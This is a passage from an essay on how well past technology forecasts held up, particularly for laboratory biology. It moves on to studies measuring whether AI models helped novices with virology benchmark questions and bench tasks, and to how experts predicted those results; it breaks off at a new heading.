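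Arb went through about a third of the non-fiction by Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein and paid contractors to help score the predictions it found. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* gives results for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. With ambiguous cases and near misses excluded, Asimov was right 44% of the time, Clarke 47% and Heinlein 32%. On difficult predictions, Asimov was right 48% of the time, while Heinlein got only one of 17 right. Asimov correctly predicted in 1964 that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars by 2014.

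Arb also separated predictions about what technology could do from predictions about how it would affect the economy or culture. Across the three writers, 110 of 216 clear-cut predictions about technology came true (51%), compared with 61 of 173 about its effects (35%). *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared American predictions with events and also found that predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than those about the technology itself. Fewer than half of all the predictions in the study had come true or were on the way to doing so. In the terms used for AI, outcome forecasts did worse than capability forecasts across all sorts of technology.

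The software engineer Dan Luu thinks Karnofsky judged the forecasts much too generously. He objects that near misses should count as wrong. Arb grouped them with ambiguous cases, and if all 69 cases in that combined category count as wrong, the overall success rate falls from 44% to 37%. A more serious objection is that Arb marked some passages as clearly right that Luu doesn't consider predictions at all, such as a string of questions about whether computers would make sport less interesting. Most of the predictions also had no date, so Arb filled in an average one.

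Luu also scored a group of well-known futurists from a list on Wikipedia, reading each prediction strictly as written. The most accurate of those with enough clear predictions got 10% right. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for predicting that technology will keep accelerating, got 7% on the same list of predictions that an admirer had scored at 86%. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, a separate group of volunteers rated 42% of his predictions for 2009 as true or weakly true and 46% as false or weakly false. Grading the same predictions can produce scores from 7% to 86%, so a hit rate depends as much on the grader as on the forecaster.

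Luu believes good forecasters know their subject deeply, and cites Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s as an example. But Luu picked the successful forecasters from memory, so they may partly have been lucky. Wise found that expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy.

### Forecasts of human-level AI

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analyzed 95 predictions of when machines would match human intelligence. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions were much like those of non-experts and those that had already failed.

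Most of the predicted dates had not yet passed, so Armstrong and Sotala could not calculate a proper hit rate. The dates that had passed were too early. For example, Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do, and his error had nothing to do with cell cultures or clinical trials.

| Archive | Forecasts | Judges | Hit rate | Direction of error |
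|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 for the year 2000 | Panel of eight | About 45% | Too bold, the only error the list allowed |
| Fye and colleagues | 310 on technology | Consultants using published evidence | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond | Early as often as late, among events that happened |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 for 2020 | Ten Army scientists | Average score 0.76 | Not measured |
| Karnofsky, on Arb's scoring | 458 for 30 or more years ahead | Arb and its contractors | 44% of clear cases | Not measured |
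| Armstrong and Sotala | 95 on human-level AI | Armstrong and Sotala | None, since most were unresolved | Too early, among those that had come due |

The hit rates in different rows are not comparable, because each team defined success differently and scored a different mix of easy and difficult forecasts. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) found few lessons in such archives. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and nobody had recorded what a simple rule or an ordinary educated person would have predicted at the time. Many forecasts were also too vague to score. A 1964 forecast that "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases would be available in 2000 could mean one vaccine for everything or several vaccines that most people could get. Comparisons between fields within one archive are safer, because the same judges applied the same rules to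 every field.

### Medicine from the human genome

None of the archives has a large category for wet-lab work, so it helps to follow a few laboratory predictions from start to finish. The Human Genome Project began in 1990 to read all the DNA in a human cell. Its American leader, the geneticist Francis Collins, and Victor McKusick published unusually specific predictions in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2001. They expected tests for a person's risk of as many as a dozen common conditions by 2010, and gene-based "designer drugs" for diabetes, high blood pressure and mental illness by 2020. They also thought that by then doctors would probably be analysing the genetic faults in every tumour and choosing the treatment to match.

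The predicted genetic tests arrived on time, but the medical benefit that people hoped would follow was still mostly missing in 2010. Companies began selling the tests to the public in 2007, and within three years they covered far more than a dozen conditions. But most of the genetic variants they looked for change a person's risk only slightly. In a 2010 study of about 19,000 women, a score combining 101 variants linked to heart disease did not improve predictions based on the usual risk factors.

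The treatments came late. Marquart, Chen and Prasad estimated in 2018 that about 8% of American patients with advanced cancer were eligible for a drug matched to their tumour's genes, and that about 5% would benefit. In 2020, most people with diabetes or high blood pressure were still taking drugs whose targets scientists had known before the genome project finished. There were some successes. Researchers found in 2003 that certain mutations in the gene *PCSK9* raise cholesterol, and in 2015 regulators approved two drugs that block the protein it makes. Twelve years is fast for a drug, but much slower than a forecast based on the speed of sequencing would have suggested.

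The Human Genome Project was due to finish sequencing in 2005, but its leaders declared it complete in April 2003. The cost of sequencing a human genome then fell from about $95 million in 2001 to less than $1,000 by 2020. Sequencing is wet-lab work with DNA, enzymes and machines, so physical experiments do not always slow progress. A sequencing machine repeats one well-defined operation, and engineers can tell within days whether a new version is cheaper and more accurate. Finding out whether a gene is a good drug target takes longer, because somebody has to make the drug and give it to patients.

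### Gene therapy

Gene therapy treats a disease by adding a working gene to a patient's cells or repairing a faulty one. Theodore Friedmann and Richard Roblin argued for it in 1972, though they opposed trying it on people until scientists understood more. The first approved trial began in September 1990, when doctors in the United States treated a four-year-old girl with an inherited immune deficiency. W. French Anderson, who led that work, wrote in *Scientific American* in 1995 that he expected gene therapy to be in regular use for many ailments within 20 years.

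But a panel that reported to the US National Institutes of Health that same year found that no trial had yet clearly shown that gene therapy worked, and it criticised researchers for overselling their results. In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died from an immune reaction to the virus that carried the gene into his body. In 2000 a French team reported that it had restored the immune systems of infants with a different inherited deficiency. But almost three years after treatment, the first of these children developed leukaemia, because the virus had inserted itself next to a gene that promotes cancer. Five of the 20 children in the French trial and a similar British one eventually developed the disease.

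The leukaemia explains much of the delay. Better reasoning might have drawn more attention to the danger, since biologists already knew that such viruses could activate cancer genes. But nobody could have learned how often the treatment would cause leukaemia in these children without waiting for years. Researchers then had to design safer viruses and follow another group of patients. In the formula *n*(*d* + *e*), *e* must be at least three years if a side effect takes that long to appear.

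By 2015, Anderson's deadline, European regulators had approved one gene therapy for an inherited disease, and hardly anyone had used it. The United States approved its first in December 2017, for a form of blindness. In 2023 British and American regulators approved Casgevy, a treatment for sickle cell disease that edits the patient's own blood stem cells. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a gene-editing drug that a team designed and made for him alone in about six months. Anderson's forecast looks about ten years early for some rare diseases and has still not come true for common ailments.

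### Fusion power

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha told a United Nations conference that scientists would learn to control it within two decades. Clarke was a little more cautious in a 1960 passage, which Arb marked as wrong. He imagined huge factories using cheap fusion power to extract metals from seawater, "perhaps before the end of this century".

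Fusion research has progressed, but more slowly than planned. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California fired 2.05 megajoules of laser light at a fuel capsule and got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy back. Its managers had aimed to reach this kind of gain by 2012. The lasers drew roughly 300 megajoules from the electricity grid, so the experiment used far more energy than it produced. ITER, a much larger international reactor in France, was due to start operating in 2016, but its managers now plan to begin research in 2034. No fusion plant supplies electricity to a grid today.

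Some forecasts for fusion power, a field often mocked for overconfidence, were conditional. In 1976 American officials published a plan with several timetables that depended on the budget. The most expensive led to a demonstration power plant around 1990, and the cheapest never led to one. Within a decade or so, actual funding had fallen below even the cheapest level. The plan failed if judged only by the 1990 date, but its forecast for low funding was closer to the truth. We cannot know whether more money would have produced a power plant by 1990.

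Fusion is a non-biological field that also depends on repeated physical experiments. A new reactor can take a decade or more to build, and some problems appear only at full size, so engineers get few chances to learn from mistakes. They cannot run a thousand small versions side by side, as Google did with strands of DNA.

### Eroom's law

In *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012), Jack Scannell and colleagues divided the number of new drugs US regulators approved each year by what companies spent on research and development, adjusted for inflation. From 1950 on, the number of new drugs per billion dollars halved about every nine years, and by 2010 it had fallen about 80-fold. They called this trend Eroom's law, reversing the spelling of "Moore" in Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles every couple of years.

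Over the same decades, many individual steps in drug research became far more productive. In the 1980s and 1990s, new methods increased the number of molecules a chemist could make in a year about 800-fold. DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster from the 1970s on, and the cost of testing a molecule against a protein fell about tenfold. A forecast of the number of new drugs based on these gains would have been far too high.

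Scannell and colleagues proposed four main causes. The first, which they called the "better than the Beatles" problem, is that a new drug has to improve on all the good old ones, which are often cheap generics. Second, regulators became more cautious after each safety scandal and seldom relaxed afterwards. Third, companies tended to add people and money to projects in the hope of finishing before their rivals. Fourth, companies put too much faith in basic research and brute force. They screened huge numbers of molecules against a single protein and assumed that a good result would carry over to patients. Scannell and Bosley later made this last idea precise in a model.

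Only the fourth cause is about the limits of laboratory tests. The first would hold back drug companies even if every experiment were instant, and the second and third concern institutions. Eroom's law also measures cost, so it does not by itself show that drugs take longer to develop. It is good evidence that a thousandfold gain in one step can fail to improve the final result, but much weaker evidence about which of the other steps was responsible.

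The decline stopped at about the time Scannell and colleagues described it. *Breaking Eroom's Law* (Ringel, Scannell and colleagues, 2020) reported that approvals per dollar had risen since around 2010. The FDA approved 21 new drugs in 2010 and 53 in 2020. The paper attributed the improvement mainly to better information about which targets cause disease, some of it from human genetics, along with more work on rare diseases and more flexible regulators. So the human genome sequence may have started to help drug development just as journalists were marking its tenth anniversary with articles about its failure. Extending the 60-year trend from 2010 would have wrongly predicted that approvals per dollar would halve again by 2019.

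### When forecasters were too pessimistic

Forecasters have often underestimated technology too. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* gives mobile phones and computers as examples that surprised even some of their developers. *A brief history of the future of manufacturing* (Youtie, Shapira and colleagues, 2007) reports that the internet spread through factories much faster than expected in the 1990s, while systems for linking up machines had disappointed in the 1980s. The underestimated technologies are mostly information technologies, which fits the idea that forecasts tend to be over-optimistic about physical work. The COVID-19 vaccines are an exception, because they depended on physical experiments and still arrived sooner than forecast.

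Before 2020, the fastest development of a vaccine for a new target had taken about four years, for mumps in the 1960s. Early in the pandemic, US officials said that a COVID-19 vaccine would take at least 12 to 18 months, and many specialists thought even this was too optimistic. In June 2020, when several vaccines were already in human trials, Kane, Kimmelman and colleagues surveyed 28 experts. Their typical best guess was that a vaccine would be available to the general public in the United States and Canada in September or October 2021, and they thought June 2021 was about the earliest possible date. US regulators authorised the first vaccine on 11 December 2020, and every American adult was eligible by 19 April 2021.

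Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus on about 10 January 2020, and Moderna had settled on the sequence for its vaccine by 13 January. Manufacturing and trials took the other eleven months, so by Amdahl's law even an instant design would have saved almost no time. The time savings came from shortening the physical work. Companies ran steps in parallel that they normally do one after another, and governments paid them to build up production before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Infections were so common that trials quickly collected enough cases to compare the vaccinated and unvaccinated groups. The vaccines were also about 95% effective, when the FDA had asked for at least 50%, which made the benefit easier to detect.

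The four-year base rate misled people because it included long waits for money, for volunteers and for the previous step to finish. It also left out years of earlier laboratory work on related coronaviruses and on mRNA, the genetic material in the first COVID-19 vaccines. The forecast for an HIV vaccine was wrong in the opposite direction, though developing one also required cell cultures, animals and large trials. In 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. A first trial began in 1987, but more than 40 years after her forecast, no HIV vaccine is on the market. HIV mutates constantly and hides inside the patient's own cells, so a vaccine has to do something that the immune system almost never manages by itself. Most people recover from COVID-19, which suggested from the beginning that a vaccine could work.

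### Physical work or general optimism?

Three collections of past forecasts suggest that physical technologies are harder to forecast. Forecasts about computing and communication were the most accurate in Albright's study. Kott and Perconti found that forecasts about information systems were more accurate than those about weapons and vehicles, and Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than those about other technologies. The three studies involved different forecasters, decades and judges, so the difference is probably real.

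But the archives provide little evidence that dependence on laboratory work is what makes forecasts fail. Forecasts about biology and health did poorly in Albright's study, but so did those about transport and lifestyle. In Mullins's study, the worst forecasts were about the economy, which don't depend on laboratory work. Forecasts of human-level AI were too early for decades, and so were many of Kurzweil's forecasts about computers. Over-optimism seems to be common wherever people list exciting things they expect to happen.

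Optimism alone doesn't fully explain the errors either. If it did, forecasts of no change should have been more accurate than forecasts of change, but Wise found no significant difference. The experts surveyed about COVID-19 vaccines were too cautious, as was anyone who extended Eroom's law past 2010.

Forecasters often had a good trend for one step and applied it to the end result. Sequencing did become cheap and screening did become fast, but neither trend directly measured how many patients would get better. Kurzweil's forecast of life expectancy is a particularly clear example. According to Luu, he predicted in 2001 that advances in genomics and drug design would soon add more than a year to life expectancy every year. At the time, it was rising by about 0.2 years annually in the United States.

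Forecasters can make this error in any field, but they have more chances to make it in laboratory medicine. The steps that computers and machines speed up are easy to measure, while results in patients arrive years later and depend on biology that early tests capture badly. That would make forecasts about treatments too optimistic even if forecasters had no special blind spot about physical work. It would also explain why they did well on sequencing, where they could directly measure the trend they wanted to predict.

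## Benchmarks and randomized trials: AI help on screen and at the bench

Benchmark scores are the easiest AI trend to measure, so forecasters often use them to predict what AI will do in a laboratory. By early 2025, some models were outscoring specialists on questions about practical laboratory work. People who worry about biological weapons began to ask whether AI could guide an untrained person through that work. Two studies published in February 2026 compared novices with and without AI, one using tasks on screen and the other using tasks at the bench. Both used models from around mid-2025, but AI made a much larger difference on screen.

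### Answering questions

The Virology Capabilities Test, released in 2025, consists of difficult practical questions, such as why an experiment has gone wrong. OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR, which evaluates AI systems.

Each question comes with several statements, and the model or person has to pick out all the true ones. Guessing at random on each statement would get a four-statement question right one time in 16 and a ten-statement question right about one time in 1,000. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could look things up, but they could not ask AI or a colleague. In their own laboratories, they could also have examined the sample or repeated the measurement.

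A model's own score does not measure how much it helps people. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) measured that help in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, using the virology test and seven other sets of biology tasks. They recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten had backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, and alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 had science or engineering backgrounds and could program. Most of them did one long computing task, either with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Everyone could search the web, and those working with AI could use several leading models and compare their answers.

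Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. Experts using only the internet had taken four of the eight tests, and novices with AI beat them on three. But the models alone often did better than novices using them, so some novices must have failed to get the best answer from a model or failed to use it.

The study had some weaknesses. Participants knew when they were using AI, which may have affected how hard they tried. A few found questions from two of the tests online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on one of those tests early. The ratio also doesn't show how well anyone did, since improvements from 5% to 21% and from 20% to 83% are both about fourfold.

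For a forecaster, the more important limit is that a benchmark question requires only a correct answer. A participant who copied every answer from a good model would have scored as well as the model, but a novice in a laboratory who gets the same correct answer still has to do the experiment.

### Novices at the bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far of whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. Earlier studies of this kind had ten participants or fewer, or covered only short tasks. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people around Boston who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half were from biological fields. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.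 For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could work in a fully equipped laboratory for four hours a day, or 156 hours in total.

The participants had five tasks: measuring small volumes with a pipette, keeping human cells alive and growing (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), producing a virus, and measuring RNA. The virus was relatively safe and could not reproduce by itself. Cell culture, cloning and virus production were the core tasks because together they model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

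Participants received safety training and a goal for each task, but no instruction in how to do it. They had to find a method themselves and choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The AI group could use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The companies' safety filters were off, so blocked requests are unlikely to explain a weak result. All participants had four hours of training in using language models before they were randomly assigned to groups.

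Participants knew which group they were in, but the people who judged their samples did not. Two coordinators collected the samples under code names and mixed those from both groups before handing them over. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome, completion of all three core tasks, before the study began.

Four people with AI and five without it completed the core tasks. The table combines the trial's main figures with rounded rates from Active Site, the research nonprofit that ran it.

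| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. For the core tasks together, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate with AI runs from 0.24 to 2.62 times the rate without it. The trial therefore could not rule out that AI cut the chance of success by about three quarters or that it more than doubled it.

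Cell culture came closest to a clear result (p = 0.059, on a test that looked only for a benefit). Participants with AI also succeeded about six days earlier and needed fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 79.7% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 62.5% of the internet group, a significant difference (p = 0.025). Nearly equal numbers dropped out of each group (13 and 12), so leaving them out is less likely to have biased the comparison. A bigger reason for caution is that Hong and colleagues tested several tasks in two ways, so one significant result could easily be due to chance.

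More people completed all the core tasks than would be expected from the separate success rates. In the AI group, 16% succeeded at cloning and 18% at virus production. If the two successes were unrelated, only about 3% would have managed both, but 5.2% did. In the internet group, the expected figure was about 2% and the actual figure was 6.6%. Cell culture does not lower these estimates further, because participants had to succeed at it before they could try virus production. The same people evidently tended to succeed at both tasks, perhaps because they were more skilled, were more persistent or kept attending. Multiplying average success rates would have underestimated their chances of completing all the tasks, as it did for the skilled laboratories in the theoretical example.

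Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model that allows for differences in difficulty between tasks and in ability between people. They estimate that AI would raise the success rate on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability that AI helps at all is 85.5%. Under this model, a very large benefit is unlikely but a useful one is possible. They did this analysis after seeing how few people had completed the tasks, which gave them more freedom to choose a method, but the other models they tried gave broadly similar estimates.

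Participants with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after pipetting into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed each step except the last step of cloning. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the 21 results are not independent. A person who reaches the fifth step of a task has also completed the first four. For each task, Hong and colleagues had also preregistered one milestone that came fairly late in the work. The AI group did better on all of these except the one for virus production.

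### Why the benefit was smaller at the bench

Part of the explanation is that very few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At the rates they saw, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. If AI had raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of finding a significant difference. Even if AI had raised it to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%.

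The trial's ratios are also hard to compare with the 4.16 that Zhang and colleagues found on screen. More than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, so the ratio would have been only 1.8 even if everyone with AI had succeeded. On screen, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it, so those without it can have been right at most about a quarter of the time, which left much more room for improvement. The web may have been a better substitute for AI on common laboratory techniques than on obscure benchmark questions.

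But room for improvement cannot explain the cloning result. Only 18% of the internet group succeeded, which left plenty of room, yet the AI group did no better. Hong and colleagues found that the models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials. Participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the others, but they asked for the right ones at about the same rate.

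Wrong advice probably did more damage than the trial's records suggested. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, analysed the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to find out where cloning had gone wrong. Before the bench work, participants had to work out which pieces of DNA would fit together, a problem a computer can solve from the sequences. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, 56 were recorded as having asked for the right pieces, but many of them had also asked for wrong pieces and then used those.

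In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces of DNA, and another four used the wrong method. The other 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. So 31 of the 48 failures followed a planning mistake, though Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that many of those 31 people might have failed at the bench anyway. Those who planned correctly may have been more careful, so 41% probably overestimates how often the others would have succeeded with the right plan.

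The reanalysis counted planning mistakes only in the AI group. The internet group had to make the same choice and succeeded at cloning about as often, so bad advice from AI may not have left anyone worse off than a web search would have. The bad advice does help explain why AI gave no advantage on a problem that seemed well suited to it. Nearly all the failures looked like bench failures in the original records, so a mistake made on a computer could be misread as a lack of manual skill.

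Novices have trouble noticing such mistakes. An expert may see that a wrong answer makes no sense, or know what to ask next. Hong and colleagues suggest that this is one reason benchmark scores overstate how useful AI is to a novice. Experts write the benchmark questions, using the correct technical terms and including the details that matter. A novice whose cell culture is dying has to work out which details to mention before the model can give a useful answer.

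The participants may also have used the models poorly. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph of the cells or equipment might have helped with troubleshooting. The people who used AI most were no more likely to succeed at cell culture than those who used it least. This is some evidence that more use alone would not have helped the others, but people who are struggling may ask more questions, which could hide a real benefit.

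Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so those with AI did not seem to lose confidence in it merely because they found the tasks harder.

A lack of hands-on skill is the explanation that best fits the usual account of tacit knowledge, and some of the evidence supports it. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, and the AI group rated it above any single model. Hong and colleagues think people may learn sterile technique, or what healthy cells look like, better by watching someone than by reading text.

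Yet 55.3% of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, far more than Hong and colleagues had expected. They thought it would be difficult because people usually learn it from an experienced colleague, so a lack of tacit skill should have hurt most there. It was also the task on which AI seemed to help most. Most people in both groups failed at cloning, which included a large problem that a computer could solve. If AI simply handled the thinking and tacit skill held everyone back, we would expect the opposite pattern.

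The comparison between the two tasks is rough, because participants started them at different times and had to meet different standards. Still, it fits the history of lasers and cell sorting, which became much easier to learn once many people had used them. Cell culture is an old technique with plenty of instructional videos, and a novice with eight weeks and unlimited attempts could learn from failures. It may require tacit skill that novices can acquire quickly.

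Another trial could distinguish between these explanations. If planning mistakes were the main problem, novices given a correct plan should do much better at cloning. If manual skill were the main problem, a correct plan would help novices little, but an experienced technician following a novice's AI-generated plan would often succeed.

### What has changed since mid-2025

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the trial's participants and handle badly written prompts better. A repeat of the trial could therefore find a larger benefit, especially for cloning.

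Two benchmarks from late 2026 are closer to everyday laboratory work than the virology test is. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench in November. Its 100 routine tasks require an AI agent to interpret raw data, including ambiguous images and the results of failed experiments. OpenAI worried that older benchmarks might miss this ambiguity because they were built around charts and images chosen for scientific papers. The tasks come from real experiments and were prepared with Ligo, a company that designs enzymes, according to *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet DeepTech.

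OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7% of the available points when allowed extra reasoning, compared with 43.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. According to DeepTech, OpenAI does not regard the higher score as proof that the model can make reliable judgements in a laboratory. When counting bacterial colonies on a plate, GPT-6 Astra missed some colonies and counted some empty spots, and its total was about 12% too high. In another task, it correctly identified two different patterns in a test result but matched them to the wrong samples, so it chose the wrong colony. A researcher who trusted that choice might not discover the mistake until a later experiment failed.

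The other benchmark tests how well AI agents decide which experiment to do next. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) describe 20 tasks that their company, Gamow Labs, built from the records of real drug discovery and genomics projects. (Rodriques (2024) introduced an older test with almost the same name, *LAB-Bench*, which has 2,457 questions in eight categories and comes from FutureHouse, an organisation that aims to automate research.) In each LabBench task, the agent receives the records that scientists had at the time of a decision and must commit to a next step. Graders check its answer against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the scientists decided.

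Reilly and colleagues ran five agents once on each task. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%, while the other three scored between 18% and 30%. With only 20 tasks, these averages are imprecise. The 95% interval for GPT-6 Astra runs from 34% to 48%.

The agents were much better at interpreting old experiments than at choosing new ones. Across all five, they met 47% of the criteria that involved identifying what something was, but only 21% of those that required choosing, committing or ranking. Thirteen criteria concerned which experiment should come first, and no agent met any of them. In one task, a compound that kills cells had activated a signalling pathway unusually strongly, and nobody knew whether the signal caused the deaths or merely accompanied them. Four of the five agents designed an experiment that could answer this, but ranked it second.

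The agents may have had the necessary knowledge but failed to use it. Reilly and colleagues took five decisions that every agent had got wrong and gave GPT-6 Astra a one-sentence hint for each, pointing to evidence it already had. It then got all five right. For the cell-killing compound, the hint was to put first the experiment that could distinguish a cause from something merely associated with the effect, and the model's score on the task rose from 20% to 75%. However, the people who wrote the hints knew the answers, and a scientist supervising a real project would not know which piece of evidence to point out.

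A score of 41% is hard to interpret because Reilly and colleagues give no human score. Another good laboratory might have chosen a different experiment for sensible reasons, and the grading would have counted that against it. Reilly and colleagues also reworked tasks that an AI system could pass too easily, which lowers scores by design. Gamow Labs is looking for partners who want more tasks of this kind, so it has a commercial interest in showing that AI agents need them.

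Even with these reservations, the results matter for Dario Amodei's case for much faster biology, which depends partly on AI choosing better experiments and so reducing *n*, the number of experimental cycles. An agent that ranks the most informative experiment second could add a cycle, and each cycle can take weeks. LabBench suggests that in September 2026 the best agents still needed a person to choose the next experiment, even when they could analyse the earlier results well.

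Choosing experiments may be easier for AI when it can test many options at once and learn from a clear measurement. In December 2025, OpenAI described a project in which GPT-5 proposed changes to a standard cloning reaction in batches of 8 to 10. Scientists ran the reactions, counted the colonies and returned the results to the model. The best changes made the reaction 79 times as efficient. Every reaction in a batch gave the model a number to improve on, so it did not have to find the one experiment that would settle a question. Google's aptamer agents worked in a similar way, with far larger batches.

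The project is evidence that AI can improve wet-lab work when experienced people do the physical part, but it was not an uplift trial because OpenAI had no comparison group of scientists trying to improve the same reaction without AI. The 79-fold gain also applies to only one step. A biologist who needs one correct colony, and already gets several, would save little time. Some proposals had to wait for a later round because the laboratory did not have the ingredients.

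No published randomized trial appears to have repeated the bench test with newer models, experienced scientists, or cameras and headsets. Experienced scientists might benefit more than novices because they can spot mistakes, or less because they already know much of what the models could tell them. Hong and colleagues suggest augmented reality, which could display instructions over a person's view of the bench and might suit skills people learn by watching. Active Site plans to repeat its study as models and users improve.

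Bench trials have trouble keeping up with the models. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and developers released four new leading models while it was running, according to a METR essay by one of the trial's co-authors. The essay proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether benchmark scores are still a good guide, but cautions that trials of expert teams will be harder because experts are hard to recruit and success is hard to define for research nobody has done before.

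Repeated trials would let forecasters estimate how much a given rise in benchmark scores improves results at the bench. The 2025 trial alone cannot provide that estimate. Its participants could switch between models from three companies, so it does not give a separate result for o3, the model that had outscored 94% of the virologists.

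## Forecasting studies: predicted laboratory results against actual ones

In August 2025, while the novice trial was still running, Active Site asked the Forecasting Research Institute to collect predictions of the results. The institute surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (generalists with a measured record of accurate forecasts). Each predicted what share of novices would complete the three core tasks with the internet alone and what share would do so with both the internet and AI.

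### Forecasts of the novice trial

Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that most forecasters overestimated how well the novices would do, with or without AI. The table gives the median forecasts and the gain and ratio calculated from them. The median biosecurity expert's forecasts were between those of the superforecasters and the virologists.

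| | Internet only | With AI | Gain (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 | 1.3 |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 | 2.25 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 | 2.0 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | 0.79 |

Only nine people in the trial completed the core tasks, so chance could have shifted the observed rates a lot. The exact 95% interval is about 2% to 15% for the internet group (5 successes in 76) and about 1% to 13% for the AI group (4 in 77). The median forecast of 12% for the internet group is inside its interval and may have been right, but the 27% forecast for the AI group is far outside. If the true rate had been 27%, a group of 77 would have had four or fewer successes in about one in a million trials. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, this would have happened in only about one in 300.

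The forecasts of AI's relative benefit were more consistent with the trial than the forecasts of the success rate. The two median forecasts imply that AI would multiply success by 2.25, which is inside the interval of 0.24 to 2.62 that Hong and colleagues reported. The ratio can fit even though the predicted success rates were too high, because the forecasters overestimated how many novices would succeed with the internet alone. If that figure were 5% and AI multiplied it by 2.25, about 11% would succeed with AI, and the trial was too small to exclude either percentage. The predicted gain of 15 percentage points is inconsistent with the trial, which is compatible with anything from roughly 10 points worse to 7 points better.

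The 27% forecast was 5.2 times the actual rate. Forecasters overestimated the internet group's success rate by a factor of 1.8 and the ratio between the groups by a factor of 2.9, which multiply to 5.2. The corresponding factors were 4.6 and 1.7 for virologists, and 1.2 and 2.5 for superforecasters. So the virologists were mainly wrong about what untrained people can do at the bench, while the superforecasters judged that quite well but overestimated how much the AI would help.

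The virologists may have been right about the AI's relative benefit. Hong and colleagues' later statistical model, which pools evidence from all the tasks, estimates that AI multiplies success on the core tasks by 1.32 (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35), and the virologists' median forecasts imply a factor of 1.3. The agreement could be a coincidence, because the ratio of two medians need not match the ratio any individual virologist expected.

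The virologists, who know the work best, misjudged novices most. Perhaps they no longer notice steps they have done hundreds of times, just as the builders of the first TEA lasers did not think to mention where the capacitor stood. The virologists may also have imagined novices with a teacher or a protocol, which the trial did not provide.

The differences between the groups are uncertain. Parry and colleagues ran four tests comparing virologists with everyone else and superforecasters with all the specialists, and none reached statistical significance (p = 0.065 to 0.727). When they repeatedly resampled the forecasters, the order of the three groups stayed the same more than 75% of the time. The list of the 15 most accurate forecasters is somewhat better evidence of a difference, as it contains ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. If accuracy were unrelated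 to group, the chance of a list without virologists would be about 1.5%. But the ranking is based on 12 questions, and if they depended on the same trial, one wrong assumption about novices could have made several of a virologist's answers less accurate.

Superforecasters do not always have an advantage over specialists. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on long-term risks with 169 superforecasters and specialists. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

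### Forecasts of the next trial

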